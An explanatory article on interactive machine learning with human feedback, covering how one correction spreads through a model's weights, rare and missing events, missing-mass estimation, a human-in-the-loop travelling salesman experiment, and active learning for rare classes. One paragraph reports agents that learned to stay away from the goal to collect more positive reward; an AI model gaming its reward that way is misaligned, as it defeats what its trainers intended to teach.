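# Interactive machine learning with human feedback, and events missing from the training data

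## How does a learning system change when a person corrects it?

In interactive machine learning, a system repeatedly shows its behaviour to people or other programs and changes in response to what they do. People may label cases, correct the system's outputs, supply examples, say which of two outputs they prefer, or take over the controls. Any such response counts as human feedback if the system uses it to update its model.

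Holzinger (2016), in *Interactive machine learning for health informatics*, recommended interactive machine learning for small data sets and rare events, where fully automatic methods lack training samples. He defined it as algorithms that interact with human or computational agents and "can optimize their learning behavior through these interactions", a definition that Yang, Zhang and Yu (2025) still cite in *Human–Machine Collaborative Learning for Streaming Data-Driven Scenarios*. He also acknowledged that there was "little quantitative evidence" on how well such algorithms work, and suspected that this was partly because the experiments are difficult, since researchers cannot copy a human participant as they can a data set.

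Whether feedback can help with an event missing from the training data depends largely on how one correction changes the numbers inside a model, and which other outputs change along with the corrected one.

### One turn of the loop

A model is a formula that turns an input into an output, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in the formula. Training data are past inputs, usually paired with the right outputs. The loss measures how far the model's outputs are from the right ones, and training changes the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss.

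A company might use a filter to estimate the probability that each incoming email is fraudulent. An email arrives from a known supplier with an invoice attached, and the filter gives it a 0.2 probability of fraud and delivers it. An accountant who has just heard that thieves control the supplier's account marks the email as fraud. The software uses this label to compute the loss for the email, then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the same email came in again, the filter would give it a higher probability of fraud, and the accountant could decide whether to correct the new estimate.

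The best-known early system of this kind is Crayons, which Fails and Olsen presented in *Interactive machine learning* (2003). It let people with no knowledge of image processing train a program to pick out parts of a camera picture, such as skin. The user paints a few strokes over skin and a few over background. The program then trains a classifier and shows how it would divide the whole picture, and the user paints again wherever the division is wrong. Knox's lecture slides, *Interactive Machine Learning*, reproduce the original example of a hand. After the first strokes, the classifier assigned too much of the hand to the background. The user painted more skin there, and the next classifier found most of the hand but also counted some of the background as skin, which the user corrected with another round of painting. The added skin strokes caused both the improvement and the new error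 because they changed how the program classified pixels that nobody had painted.

The phrase "interactive machine learning" was in use by 2001, when Ware and colleagues published *Interactive machine learning: letting users build classifiers*. In their study, people built classifiers by hand using a two-dimensional visual display, without help from a learning algorithm. This worked well when a few attributes were enough for good predictions, but standard algorithms did better when many attributes interacted. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014), a survey of the field, distinguishes interactive systems by how their models update: each update immediately follows the user's input, concerns one aspect of the model, and is small. The survey contrasts this with the development of a protein taxonomy, where biochemists could comment on a clustering only at meetings. Machine-learning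 specialists then adjusted the settings and computed a new clustering.

Dudley and Kristensson (2018) point out in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning* that ordinary training on the same Crayons brushstrokes, collected in one batch, could have produced the same final model. The feedback loop matters because of the data it brings in. Crayons users painted where they saw errors, and they couldn't know where those would be until the classifier had made them.

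Researchers usually sort the methods by who picks the cases. In active learning, the system picks a case, often one where its prediction is very uncertain, and the person answers. In interactive machine learning in the narrow sense, the person looks over the outputs and picks what to correct. In machine teaching, the person knows in advance what the model should learn to do and designs a set of examples to teach it. Stübinger and Grosch (2026) call active learning model-driven and interactive machine learning user-driven in *Closing the AI-Loop*.

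The line between systems where the person chooses the examples and systems where the learner does is not very firm. Crayons at first gave its users no hint about which pixels to paint. *Guided Interactive Machine Learning*, a thesis at Brigham Young University, then tested seven active-learning techniques as guidance. Amershi and colleagues report a study in which people taught a robot that asked constant questions, and some participants lost track of what they were teaching. Participants preferred a version that let them decide when the robot could ask, and that robot learned just as fast. All these arrangements are interactive machine learning under Holzinger's definition. This broad definition seems more useful, since a label changes the parameters in the same way whoever chose the example.

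### What each kind of feedback leaves open

| Form | What the person does | What it conveys | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Names the class of a case | The right output for this case | Which features of the case made it right |
| Correction | Replaces a wrong output with the right one | The right output, and the fact that the model missed it | How far the error extends; whether the outputs that nobody corrected were right |
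| New example | Finds or writes a case and gives its output | A case that the data may have lacked | How often such cases occur; where the category ends |
| Rule or explanation | States a reason or a condition that should decide the output | Which features matter, across many cases | Exceptions; what to do if the model has no feature that matches the words |
| Rating | Scores an output, say from 1 to 5 | How good this output seemed to this person | What a better output would be; what the person takes the scale to mean |
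| Preference | Picks the better of two outputs | The order of the two | How much better the winner is; whether either is acceptable |
| Intervention | Takes over a running system | What the person did from the takeover on | Which earlier action caused the trouble; what would have happened without the takeover |

Designers have run into most of the gaps in the last column, including the one for ratings. In an experiment that Amershi and colleagues recount, Thomaz and Breazeal had people train a simulated agent to bake a cake by giving it rewards. The instructions said that participants could not tell the agent which action to take next, but they tried to anyway, by giving positive rewards to objects they wanted it to pick up, such as an empty bowl. The algorithm treated these rewards as feedback on what the agent had already done, although people had meant them as advice about what to do next.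 The agent did significantly better once the researchers changed the algorithm to use that advice.

Thomaz and Breazeal also noticed that people give more positive rewards than negative ones. Knox and Stone confirmed this and found that, as a result, many agents learned to avoid the goal that people were teaching them to reach. These agents maximised reward over the long run, and the task ended at the goal, so when rewards were mostly positive, they could collect more by staying away from it.

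Labels and corrections can be ambiguous. Dudley and Kristensson observe that a person may sort examples by something the system does not or cannot represent, so the model cannot use the label properly even though it is correct. It can also be unclear what a person means by not choosing an example. ReGroup, a tool that suggests members for a contact group, treats each contact the user skips as an implied negative example, although the user may not have meant to reject that contact.

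An explanation can name the features that matter, which a bare label does not. People seem to want to give explanations. When Stumpf and colleagues showed participants paper mock-ups of an email classifier and let them respond freely, they collected about 500 pieces of feedback, including suggestions to add features and change the weight of existing ones. Wondimu, Visser and Buche (2022), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, describe two systems that accept such feedback. CAIPI displays an explanation next to each prediction, so the user can respond to the reasons as well as the answer. In an argument-based system by Mozina, a domain expert supplies reasons for the cases the model gets badly wrong, and the model retrains with those reasons as constraints.

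### How far one correction reaches

In logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, the effect of a correction can be calculated exactly. The model represents each case as a list of features x and has a list w with one weight for each feature. It multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results to get the score w·x. The probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)), so a score of zero gives a probability of 0.5 and a higher score gives a higher probability.

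Let y be the answer that the person gives, 1 for fraud and 0 for honest mail. The usual loss is −log p if y is 1 and −log(1 − p) if y is 0. In both cases its slope with respect to the weights works out to (p − y)x. A training step moves the weights against the slope, by an amount that depends on a step size η:

w_new = w + η(y − p)x

Now take any other case x'. Its score was w·x' and becomes w_new·x', and the difference is

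η(y − p)(x·x')

The factor y − p is the prediction gap, the difference between the person's answer and the model's. It is large when the model was confidently wrong and close to zero when the person confirms what the model predicted. The factor x·x' measures how much the two cases have in common.

Suppose the email filter uses three features: whether the message mentions an invoice, whether it has an attachment, and whether it comes from an unknown sender. Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, so the accountant's message is x = (1,1,0). With η = 0.5, p = 0.2 and y = 1, the product η(y − p) is 0.4. A message that mentions an invoice and comes from an unknown sender, (1,0,1), shares one feature with the corrected message, so its score rises by 0.4. A message whose only feature is the unknown sender, (0,0,1), shares none, so its score does not change.

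A single small update may not change the decision, even on the case the person corrected. The corrected message has both features, so its log-odds of being spam rise by 0.8. This raises its probability from 0.2 to about 0.36, and a filter that blocks mail at 0.5 would still deliver it. A second identical report raises the probability to 0.51, which is enough to block it.

The formula spreads a correction whether or not the effect is desirable. If (1,0,1) is an honest invoice from a new customer, the accountant's correct report has made the filter worse on it. Most practical models also include a constant term, which acts as a feature that every case has. With that term, the score for (0,0,1) would also rise by 0.4, but only because the correction raises the score of all mail, not because the filter has learned anything about unknown senders.

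Amershi and colleagues describe a text classifier, built by Kulesza and colleagues, that displayed how strongly it associated each word with each topic. Users could change an association by dragging a bar. Most participants significantly improved their classifiers, but they had trouble understanding why adjusting one word changed the predictions for seemingly unrelated items. Those items presumably all contained the word.

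In a linear model, correcting one case changes the prediction for an unseen case only through the features they share. Corrections to other cases can therefore improve predictions for an event that recombines familiar features. If an event consists entirely of features that no training case had, the weights on those features stay at their initial values.

Neural networks complicate this because they compute their own features. The layers of a network turn the raw input into a long list of numbers, h(x), and the last layer scores that list much as logistic regression scores x. If training changes only the last layer, the same formula applies with h(x)·h(x') in place of x·x'. Two fraudulent emails with no words in common may share a learned feature, something like "asks for money in a hurry", so a correction to one will help with the other. But two messages that any accountant would group together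 may have few learned features in common, and then a correction to one will do little for the other.

If training changes all the layers, the similarity becomes a product of gradients. The gradient of a case, ∇f(x), lists how much its score f(x) would change for a tiny change in each parameter. To a first approximation, one correction shifts the score of x' by

η(y − p)(∇f(x)·∇f(x'))

For logistic regression, the gradient is x, so this reduces to the earlier formula. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) gives the version for language models, where the output is a set of probabilities and the product becomes a matrix called the empirical neural tangent kernel. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, similarly splits the influence of one example on another into a similarity, a prediction gap and a third factor that converts changes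 in score into changes in probability.

This similarity can shift as the network's features develop, and it stays almost constant only in very wide networks with very small training steps, as Ren, Guo and Sutherland note in *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022). Lee, Smith and colleagues argue in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) that networks learn in distinct stages and that the influence of one sample on another changes from stage to stage. However, *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that during fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained language model, the direction of the similarity stays very stable even though its size does not. The two findings are compatible because fine-tuning is short compared with the training that precedes it. Together, they suggest that the same correction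 could affect a model's other outputs differently depending on when in training it arrives.

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, measured how newly learned information spreads to a language model's other answers. They generated 1,320 short texts, ranging from plain facts to scrambled words, each with one of twelve keywords. They trained models on one text at a time by putting it into 20 to 40 consecutive batches. After training on a text that linked the colour vermilion with joy, the model also gave vermilion as a colour of polluted water, sand and human skin. The effect was much weaker, though not zero, for prompts on unrelated themes such as countries or jobs. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), a model fine-tuned on a made-up claim that mammals appeared 79 million years ago also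 gave 79 for their running speed.

This is roughly what the formula predicts, except that a person would not have picked the shared feature. The prompts about sand and about joy both ask for a colour, and apparently that was enough to link them. A single ordinary correction should have a much smaller effect, because these texts were artificial and the models were trained on each of them many times.

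Sun and colleagues could also predict before training how much a keyword would spread to other prompts. It spread if the model gave it a probability below about one in a thousand in its sentence, and hardly spread above that. A larger effect for less likely words fits the prediction gap, but the gap alone cannot explain a threshold that low, because 1 − p barely differs between p = 0.1 and p = 0.001. The spread may depend on the number of repetitions over which the gap stays wide, but that is a guess. By augmenting the text or discarding the largest parameter changes, they cut the unwanted spread by 50 to 95 per cent while the model still learned the text.

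### Corrections that leave the parameters alone

In many current systems, a correction doesn't change the model's parameters. Suppose a user corrects a chatbot by telling it that the firm's financial year starts in April. The software adds that sentence to the context, which is the text the model processes before each reply. The next answer is different because the input has changed. In a new conversation the mistake returns, unless the product has saved a note and inserts it into the context again. This looks like learning to the user, who can't tell from the improved answer whether the model has changed.

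Changing a model's parameters affects everyone who uses it, on every input that shares the relevant features, for as long as that version stays in service. A correction written in the context affects only the conversations that contain it, and even there, how well the model applies it to a related question depends on its earlier training.

A person can also change the rule that turns a model's output into a decision, without changing the model's weights. Amershi and colleagues describe ManiMatrix, a tool that shows users a table of a classifier's right and wrong predictions and lets them ask for fewer errors of a given type. The tool then recalculates where to draw the line between the classes to minimise the expected cost of errors. In the email example, blocking a message is worthwhile if p times the cost of a missed fraud exceeds (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. If a missed fraud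 costs twice as much as a false alarm, the threshold drops from one half to one third, and the filter blocks the accountant's message, which scored 0.36 after a single correction. It also blocks every other message that scores between one third and one half, whatever its features.

Developers often combine these routes. They may save conversations in which users objected to an answer and train on them months later, sometimes through a reward model, a second model that scores outputs. The remark about the financial year begins to affect other users only after this training, through the features their questions share with the original one.

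## What does it mean for an event to be missing, and why might a person help?

A missing event is a kind of case that has no example in the labelled training data. A rare event makes up a very small share of the cases a system handles, whether or not it appears in the data. Most missing events are rare, but some are common. If a company trains its email filter and then opens an office in Poland, the filter may receive hundreds of Polish invoices in the first month, even though its training data contained none.

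A model can also be right about an event missing from its training data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) recounts Kalai and Vempala's distinction between arbitrary facts, which a model has to observe, and systematic facts, which follow from rules. The sum of two particular eight-digit numbers has probably never appeared in any training text, but a model that has learned to add can work it out. A stranger's birthday doesn't follow from any rule, so the model would have to observe it. Email fraud is somewhere in between, because a new scam usually reuses parts of old ones.

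### Where someone could find an example

Sometimes the event is already in the pool, the collection of unlabelled cases from which a system can pick some to show to people, but the developers don't know it. Holzinger gives the example of CADASIL, an inherited disease that causes strokes and affects about 5 in 100,000 people. A hospital network with scans of 60,000 people probably has at least one from a CADASIL patient. If no doctor has entered the diagnosis, a model trained on the network's labels has no example of the disease, even though the scan is on the server. A neurologist who opened the scan could label it, but a person or a program first has to pick it out from the scans of 60,000 people.

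Other events are absent from the stored data, but the system will encounter them in use. Suppose engineers train a self-driving car on recordings from a city without trams and then send it to a city that has them. Labeling every old recording would not help, because none of them shows a tram. When the car comes across one, the safety driver can take over, and the car can store the scene and what the driver did. This works only if someone is there to respond when the event happens.

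Some people also know about events that none of the developers' data record. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Its three answers were 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. If the date was nowhere in the model's training text, Kalai could still supply it in one sentence. If he only marked each answer as wrong, he would see about 180 different dates, on average, before the right one came up.

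But people can't always put what they know into words. Holzinger points out that doctors often make reliable diagnoses without being able to explain their rules. Such knowledge may only come out when someone shows the doctor a case.

Finally, an event may be known to no one. When a drug goes on sale, it may have a side effect that no patient in the trials suffered. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, warns that the absence of a side effect from the trials doesn't mean the drug is free of it. No doctor can describe this side effect or write an example of it. Even after the first patients fall ill, their doctors may put the symptoms down to something else. The hospital's records would then contain the event, but an expert asked to label them would give the wrong label.

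An event can move from one of these situations to another. Once a doctor connects the symptoms with the drug, people know about the side effect, and she can look for it in older records. So how a person could help depends on what people know at the time and on what the data contain.

### How many cases it takes to meet a rare event

Suppose an event makes up a share p of all cases. A case picked at random is something else with probability 1 − p, and n independent random cases are all something else with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of meeting the event at least once is therefore

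1 − (1 − p)^n

If an event occurs once in 10,000 cases, a random sample of 1,000 cases has about a 10 per cent chance of including it at least once, and a sample of 10,000 has a 63 per cent chance. If p is the event's frequency, the chance that a sample of n cases misses it is (1 − p)^n. For a 95 per cent chance of including it, this must equal 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, n is about 3/p. That makes 30,000 cases for an event of one in 10,000, and 60,000 people for CADASIL.

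If a person has to look at every case and each takes half a minute, 30,000 labels take 250 hours and yield three examples of the event on average. One example may not be enough for the model to learn from, and a 95 per cent chance of finding at least ten requires labelling about 157,000 cases.

Drug researchers use the same formula in reverse. If a side effect did not occur in any of n patients, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its frequency is about 3/n. If a trial of 3,000 patients has no cases of liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* adds that regulators' guidance uses this limit to assign frequencies to side effects that doctors report only after the drug is on sale. This can make some of them look more common than they are, because 3/n is the highest plausible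 rate, not the most likely one.

For very rare events, the amount of data needed becomes impractically large. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This distance is again 3/p. Kalra and Paddock concluded that the test fleets of the time would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive such distances. These figures are for proving safety, and learning may need far fewer miles, because a car gets into difficult situations much more often than it kills someone, and a safety driver can correct it in any of them.

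The formula also assumes that cases are independent, but many rare events come in clusters. Thieves who take over a supplier's account may send forty emails in one afternoon and then none for a year. A pool of 30,000 emails collected in other months would contain none of them.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

The formula requires p, which nobody can measure directly for an event that has never been observed. However, Good–Turing estimation can be used to estimate the total share of future cases that will be of unseen kinds. Alan Turing developed the method while working on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. It divides the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once by the number of cases observed. If a company sorts 1,000 emails into kinds and finds 12 kinds with a single email each, about 1.2 per cent of future emails should be of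 kinds it has not seen.

We can see why this works by setting aside each of the 1,000 emails in turn and checking whether the other 999 include another of the same kind. For exactly 12 of the 1,000, they don't, so each of those 12 would have been a new kind of email if it had arrived last.

A kind with frequency p is still unseen after n cases with probability (1 − p)^n. The missing mass is the share of future cases that belong to unseen kinds, so its expected value is the sum of p(1 − p)^n over all kinds. *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) starts from this formula. The expected number of kinds that occur exactly once is the sum of np(1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives the sum of p(1 − p)^(n−1), which is the expected missing mass after n − 1 cases instead of n. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, but the difference hardly matters with 1,000 emails.

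The sum also shows that the missing mass has to come from many kinds. Each kind contributes p(1 − p)^n, which is largest when p is 1/(n + 1). For n = 1,000 that maximum is about 0.037 per cent, so an expected missing mass of 1.2 per cent requires at least 33 kinds, and probably many more. If an accountant teaches the filter one kind perfectly, most of the gap remains unless the correction also carries over to the others.

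The figure of 1.2 per cent is rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case expected squared error between 0.608/n and 0.617/n for n cases. For 1,000 cases, this corresponds to an error of about 2.5 percentage points, twice the estimate. The error should usually be smaller when few kinds occur only once, as here. But *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that the ratio of the estimate to the true share does not always approach one as the sample grows, and that no other estimator can guarantee this without assumptions about how frequent the different kinds are.

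In practice, someone also has to decide what counts as a kind. If the company sorts its emails only into fraud and honest mail, neither kind occurs just once and the estimate is zero. If every distinct text is its own kind, nearly all of them occur once and the estimate is close to 100 per cent. Choosing a sensible division takes human judgement about which emails the filter should treat alike. The estimate also doesn't show which kinds are missing or how much damage they could do. It relies on future emails coming from the same mix as past ones, so it doesn't account for a fraud that becomes possible only when the company changes its payment system.

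*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) applies the method to facts in a language model's training text. If many facts appear there exactly once, many others probably do not appear at all, and a model that answers questions about them anyway has to guess. Kalai and colleagues give an example: if 20 per cent of birthday facts occur only once in the training data, one should expect errors on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts. This applies to base models, which have been trained to predict text but have not yet been trained further, for example on human feedback. It is not a minimum error rate for every possible model, since one that always answered "I don't know" would make no such errors.

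Kalai and colleagues also mention an interactive remedy. Hanneke and colleagues (2018) analysed an algorithm that trains a language model by having an outside judge, who could be a person, check whether the model's outputs are valid. The algorithm needs a reasonable amount of data, but too much computation to be practical.

### Holzinger's argument for involving people

Holzinger gives two reasons to involve people in learning from rare events. People can learn patterns from relatively few examples, whereas standard supervised learning needs large data sets. They also bring knowledge from elsewhere. When a patient arrives at a hospital, a doctor can take in the whole situation at a glance because she can transfer what she learned from earlier patients.

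As evidence that people can generalise, Holzinger cites work on extrapolation by Wilson and colleagues. *Towards interactive Machine Learning (iML)* (Holzinger, Plass and colleagues, 2016) describes the experiment, in which participants saw a series of mathematical functions and had to judge how each would continue. According to Holzinger, standard learning methods struggle with some extrapolation problems that are trivial for people. He also acknowledges that human ability has limits, since people are excellent at finding patterns in up to three dimensions but most biomedical data have far more.

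Holzinger acknowledged a shortage of quantitative evidence in 2016. He also wrote that there was practically no evidence of how the interaction might improve the algorithms. This second gap seems more serious for rare events, because a person's ability to learn from a few examples doesn't automatically transfer to the model.

A neurologist who has seen two CADASIL patients may recognise the third. When she labels the first two scans, the model receives two images and the name of a disease, and how well it generalises from them depends on its own features, as with the email filter. Her ability to generalise helps the model only if it leads to more or better feedback. For example, she might find twenty similar scans or point to the part of the image that let her recognise the disease.

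The argument from outside knowledge is stronger. No algorithm could extract Kalai's birthday from data that lack it, but a person who knows it can add it. Outside knowledge doesn't help with an event that nobody knows about. In that case, a person who learns quickly can help only after the first cases have appeared, by working out what they have in common before there are enough of them for a model to learn from.

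### The travelling salesman experiment

Two years later, Holzinger, Plass, Kickmeier-Rust and colleagues published an experiment to address the lack of evidence, *Experimental evidence for the human in the algorithmic loop* (online 2018, in print 2019). The task was the travelling salesman problem, in which the solver is given the distances between cities and must find the shortest round trip that visits each city once. The number of possible trips grows so fast that a computer can't check them all for a large map. Even 14 cities allow 13!, or about 6.2 billion, orders from a fixed starting point.

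The team used ant colony optimisation, an algorithm modelled on how ants find short paths to food. Simulated ants build round trips one city at a time. Each link between two cities has a number called its pheromone, and an ant picks the next city with a probability proportional to the pheromone on the link divided by the square of the distance. After each round, the program adds pheromone to links on good trips and reduces it slightly everywhere else. Over many rounds, the ants settle on a short trip, though not always the shortest.

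Holzinger and colleagues had already tested human intervention in 2016, on a map of 14 cities in Burma. With 20 ants and 250 rounds, the algorithm alone missed the shortest trip. It found that trip within the same 250 rounds after a user intervened four times, raising the pheromone on one link and lowering it on the links around it. The researchers gave no statistics. They also knew the shortest trip beforehand, and the link the user strengthened was part of it. The demonstration therefore shows that a correct hint speeds up the search, but not that people can supply correct hints.

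The later experiment did test whether they can. The team built a browser game, *Traveling Snakesman*, in which the player steers a snake to eat all the apples on the screen as fast as possible. Each apple represented a city. Whenever the snake ate one, the program multiplied the pheromone on the link from the previous apple by 5 and ran five more rounds of the algorithm. The players did not notice that they were influencing a search. Twenty-six students played 95 games on three fixed maps of increasing difficulty, and the team also ran the algorithm without a player for each game.

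For example, an ant with three equally attractive cities left to choose from has a one-third probability of choosing each. If the player has just travelled along the link to one of them, a factor of 5 raises that city's probability to 5/7, or 71 per cent. A factor of 2 would raise it to 50 per cent.

On all three maps, the algorithm found shorter trips on average with the players' input:

| Map | Mean trip, algorithm alone (millions) | Mean trip with players (millions) | Reduction | Reported relative improvement |
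|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.49 | 4.38 | 2.5% | 0.139 |
| 2 | 36.28 | 35.84 | 1.2% | 0.102 |
| 3 | 44.25 | 43.23 | 2.3% | 0.081 |

The last column is based on distances that the team rescaled to a range from 0 to 1 to compare the maps, so it does not show that trips became 8 to 14 per cent shorter. The percentages in the fourth column are calculated from the unscaled means. The improvements were statistically significant on each map (p = 0.002 on the third and below 0.001 on the others). The players' own trips were longer than those the algorithm found with their help, so the combination did better than either alone.

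Even this modest result calls for some caution. The team first tried a factor of 2, which had no significant effect. It then tried several other values and settled on 5, because larger ones made the results worse by giving too much weight to players' mistakes. Choosing a setting because it works tends to inflate the measured benefit unless the researchers then test it on fresh games, and the article does not mention such a test. The statistical tests also treat games as separate observations, although some students must have played the first map more than once. Finally, on one of the three maps, the algorithm found the shortest trip without the players' help.

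The hints may also not have needed to come from a person. The article cites earlier research in which people mostly solved such problems by going to the nearest unvisited city, a rule that takes a few lines of code. A third group of runs, in which a program boosted the links chosen by this rule, would have shown whether the students contributed anything more. One version of the game recommended the next apple based on the pheromone, so some players may have been giving the algorithm's own suggestions back to it.

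The experiment has even less to do with missing events. Every city was on the map from the start, and the program had all the distances and could calculate the exact length of any trip. The students supplied no fact that the computer lacked. At most, they directed its search towards promising trips, which the team suspects they could do because people get an intuitive overview of a map at first sight. According to the 2016 article, this intuition works best with about 10 to 150 cities.

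The algorithm also learned nothing that it could use elsewhere. Each game started a new search, so a player's influence on the pheromone ended with that game. Feedback on a missing event is meant to improve the model's output on later cases of the same kind. Holzinger's original article claimed that people can narrow down searches that are too large for a computer and that they can help where examples are scarce. The snake game offers some support for the first claim. A test of the second would have to withhold some kind of case from the training data, let people give feedback, and then measure the model's errors on new cases of that kind.

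## Can a system find rare cases by asking people for labels?

One label is enough to bring a missing event into the training data if the event is somewhere in the pool. The hard part is choosing which cases to show people. A neurologist who has time to review 500 randomly chosen scans out of the 60,000 has about a 1 in 40 chance of seeing a CADASIL patient. Active learning uses the model's outputs to choose the cases instead, and developers hope that this works better than random selection.

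### The active learning loop

Active learning starts with a pool of unlabelled cases, a few labelled ones and a limit on label queries, which are requests for a person to label a case the system has chosen. The system trains a classifier on the labelled cases and uses it to score each case in the pool by how useful a label would be. A person labels the highest-scoring case, and the system adds it to the training data, retrains the classifier and scores the pool again. This repeats until the system reaches the query limit. In practice, the system usually picks a batch of cases between training runs, because retraining after every label takes too long.

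The most common scores measure uncertainty, and one of them is entropy:

s(x) = −Σ P(y|x) log P(y|x)

Here P(y|x) is the probability the model gives class y for case x, and the sum runs over all classes. The entropy is zero if one class has a probability of 1, and highest if all classes are equally probable. Suppose the email filter gives three messages fraud probabilities of 0.02, 0.45 and 0.90. With logarithms to base 2, their entropies are 0.14, 0.99 and 0.47, so the accountant gets the second message. A simpler method, least confidence, selects the case whose most probable class has the lowest probability. With only two classes, both methods select the case whose class probabilities are closest to 0.5.

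*Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) describes a problem where choosing which cases to label means far fewer labels are needed. Cases are points on a line from 0 to 1, and every point above an unknown threshold is positive. The learner first requests a label for 0.5. If the label is positive, the threshold must be at or below 0.5, so the learner next asks about 0.25. Each label halves the remaining range, so ten labels locate the threshold to within 0.001. With randomly chosen points, this would take a thousand labels or more.

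### Why a model is not uncertain about a class it has never seen

The entropy formula measures uncertainty only among the classes in the labelled data. The model's probabilities for these classes add up to one, so it gives no probability to any other class, however strange the case is.

*Exemplar Guided Active Learning* (Hartford, Leyton-Brown and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem of rare classes with the word "bass", which on the internet usually relates to music and rarely means the fish. If someone labels 50 sentences that are all about music, and music is the only class, the classifier gives it a probability of 1 for every sentence in the pool. Every sentence then has zero entropy, so the system might as well pick at random.

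With two known classes, choosing sentences by entropy can be worse than choosing at random for finding a third. If the labels distinguish bass guitars from bass frequencies, the classifier might give "he pulled a bass into the boat" a probability of 0.97 for the guitar. The entropy is then only 0.19 bits, so the sentence goes near the bottom of the labeling queue. A random choice would have given it the same chance as any other sentence.

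This can also happen when the class is familiar. The email filter was trained on many fraudulent emails, but perhaps none from a known supplier's account. If it has learned to treat mail from known suppliers as honest, it may give the first fraudulent message from one a fraud probability of 0.02. This is a confident error, a wrong output given with high confidence, so uncertainty sampling will not select the message for the accountant to label.

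Uncertainty sampling can sometimes find rare cases. The model may happen to give an unfamiliar case a probability near 0.5, and Hartford and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the method evens out the classes in the labelled data when one is only moderately rarer than the other. But when the imbalance is extreme, the labelling budget may run out before the first rare example is found.

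Coleman, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*, tested a method that instead spreads the queries evenly over the pool, so that no region goes unlabelled. They found that it never did better than random sampling. A rare concept occupies only a small part of the pool, so evenly spread queries seldom land on it.

### A lower bound on the number of labels

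For some problems, no rule for choosing queries can avoid a long search. Beygelzimer and colleagues credit Dasgupta (2005) with showing that a learner that can only request labels needs a number of queries at least proportional to 1/ε to learn an interval on a line with an error of at most ε.

Cases are again spread evenly over the line from 0 to 1, but now the positive ones lie inside a single unknown interval. The final classifier's permitted error is 0.001, or one case in a thousand. The line can be divided into 500 disjoint pieces of width 0.002. Even if the learner knows that the positive interval is one of these pieces, a negative answer rules out only the piece containing the queried case.

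If the learner stops after 498 negative answers, at least two pieces, A and B, have not been queried, and either could be the positive one. The correct classifier if A is positive and the correct classifier if B is positive disagree on both pieces, which together make up 0.004 of the line. Whatever classifier the learner chooses, its errors in these two cases must therefore add up to at least 0.004, so at least one of them is 0.002 or more, twice the permitted error. The learner therefore needs at least 499 queries to be sure of success. For a permitted error ε, the same argument gives about 1/(2ε) queries, so halving the permitted error doubles the number of labels needed.

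Accepting some chance of failure doesn't reduce the number of queries much either. If the positive piece is equally likely to be any of the 500, k queries find it with a probability of at most k/500, and the learner can add one guess at the end. An even chance of success takes at least 249 queries. A 95 per cent chance takes about 475 well-chosen queries or 1,500 random ones, so choosing the cases reduces the number of labels by a factor of three at best. In the threshold problem, it reduced the number from a thousand to ten, because the learner knows from the start that there are positive points at one end and negative points at the other. Given a single positive example, the learner could find each end of the interval in the same way, with about 20 labels in all.

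The bound describes a worst case in which the negative cases give no information about where the positive ones are. Positive cases are often easier to find in real data. Photographs of harbour seals, for example, look alike, and a search can use that resemblance if it has something to compare them with.

### Searching near a few known positives

Coleman and colleagues start with five known positives. A network already trained on other images turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers like the learned features h(x) of an email. Images with similar content tend to have embeddings that are close together. The system scores only the nearest neighbours of labelled images. Whenever someone labels another image, its neighbours are added to the candidates.

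For their main test, Coleman and colleagues used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained the network on half the classes and treated the other half as unseen. This gave them a pool of 639,906 images and 450 rare concepts to look for, each making up 0.11 to 0.20 per cent of the pool. The search for each concept began with 5 positive and 95 negative images and continued to 2,000 labels, which the program looked up in the data set.

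The measure was average precision, which is close to 1 if the classifier ranks nearly all images of the concept above the rest. Averaged over the concepts, uncertainty sampling reached 0.695 and random sampling 0.436. Labels for the entire pool gave 0.699, so the 2,000 labels chosen by uncertainty sampling produced almost the same precision as all 640,000.

Most of this gain came from active learning with a good start, rather than from the similarity search. Uncertainty sampling over the whole pool also reached 0.695, and picking at random among the neighbours raised the random score only to 0.498. The similarity search saved computing time. In a test on 10 billion images, with labels from hired annotators, choosing each batch this way took seconds on one machine, while scoring the whole collection took several minutes on a cluster with tens of thousands of processor cores.

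Sometimes the aim is to find as many examples as possible, as when lawyers have to hand over every relevant document in a case. The system can then ask people to label the cases it rates most likely to be positive instead of the most uncertain ones. On ImageNet, this rule found 74 per cent of each concept's images on average, compared with 57 per cent for uncertainty sampling. For a concept with 1,000 images in the pool, that is 740 images, whereas a random sample of 2,000 would contain about three. Despite the extra positives, the classifier's average precision was practically the same under both rules.

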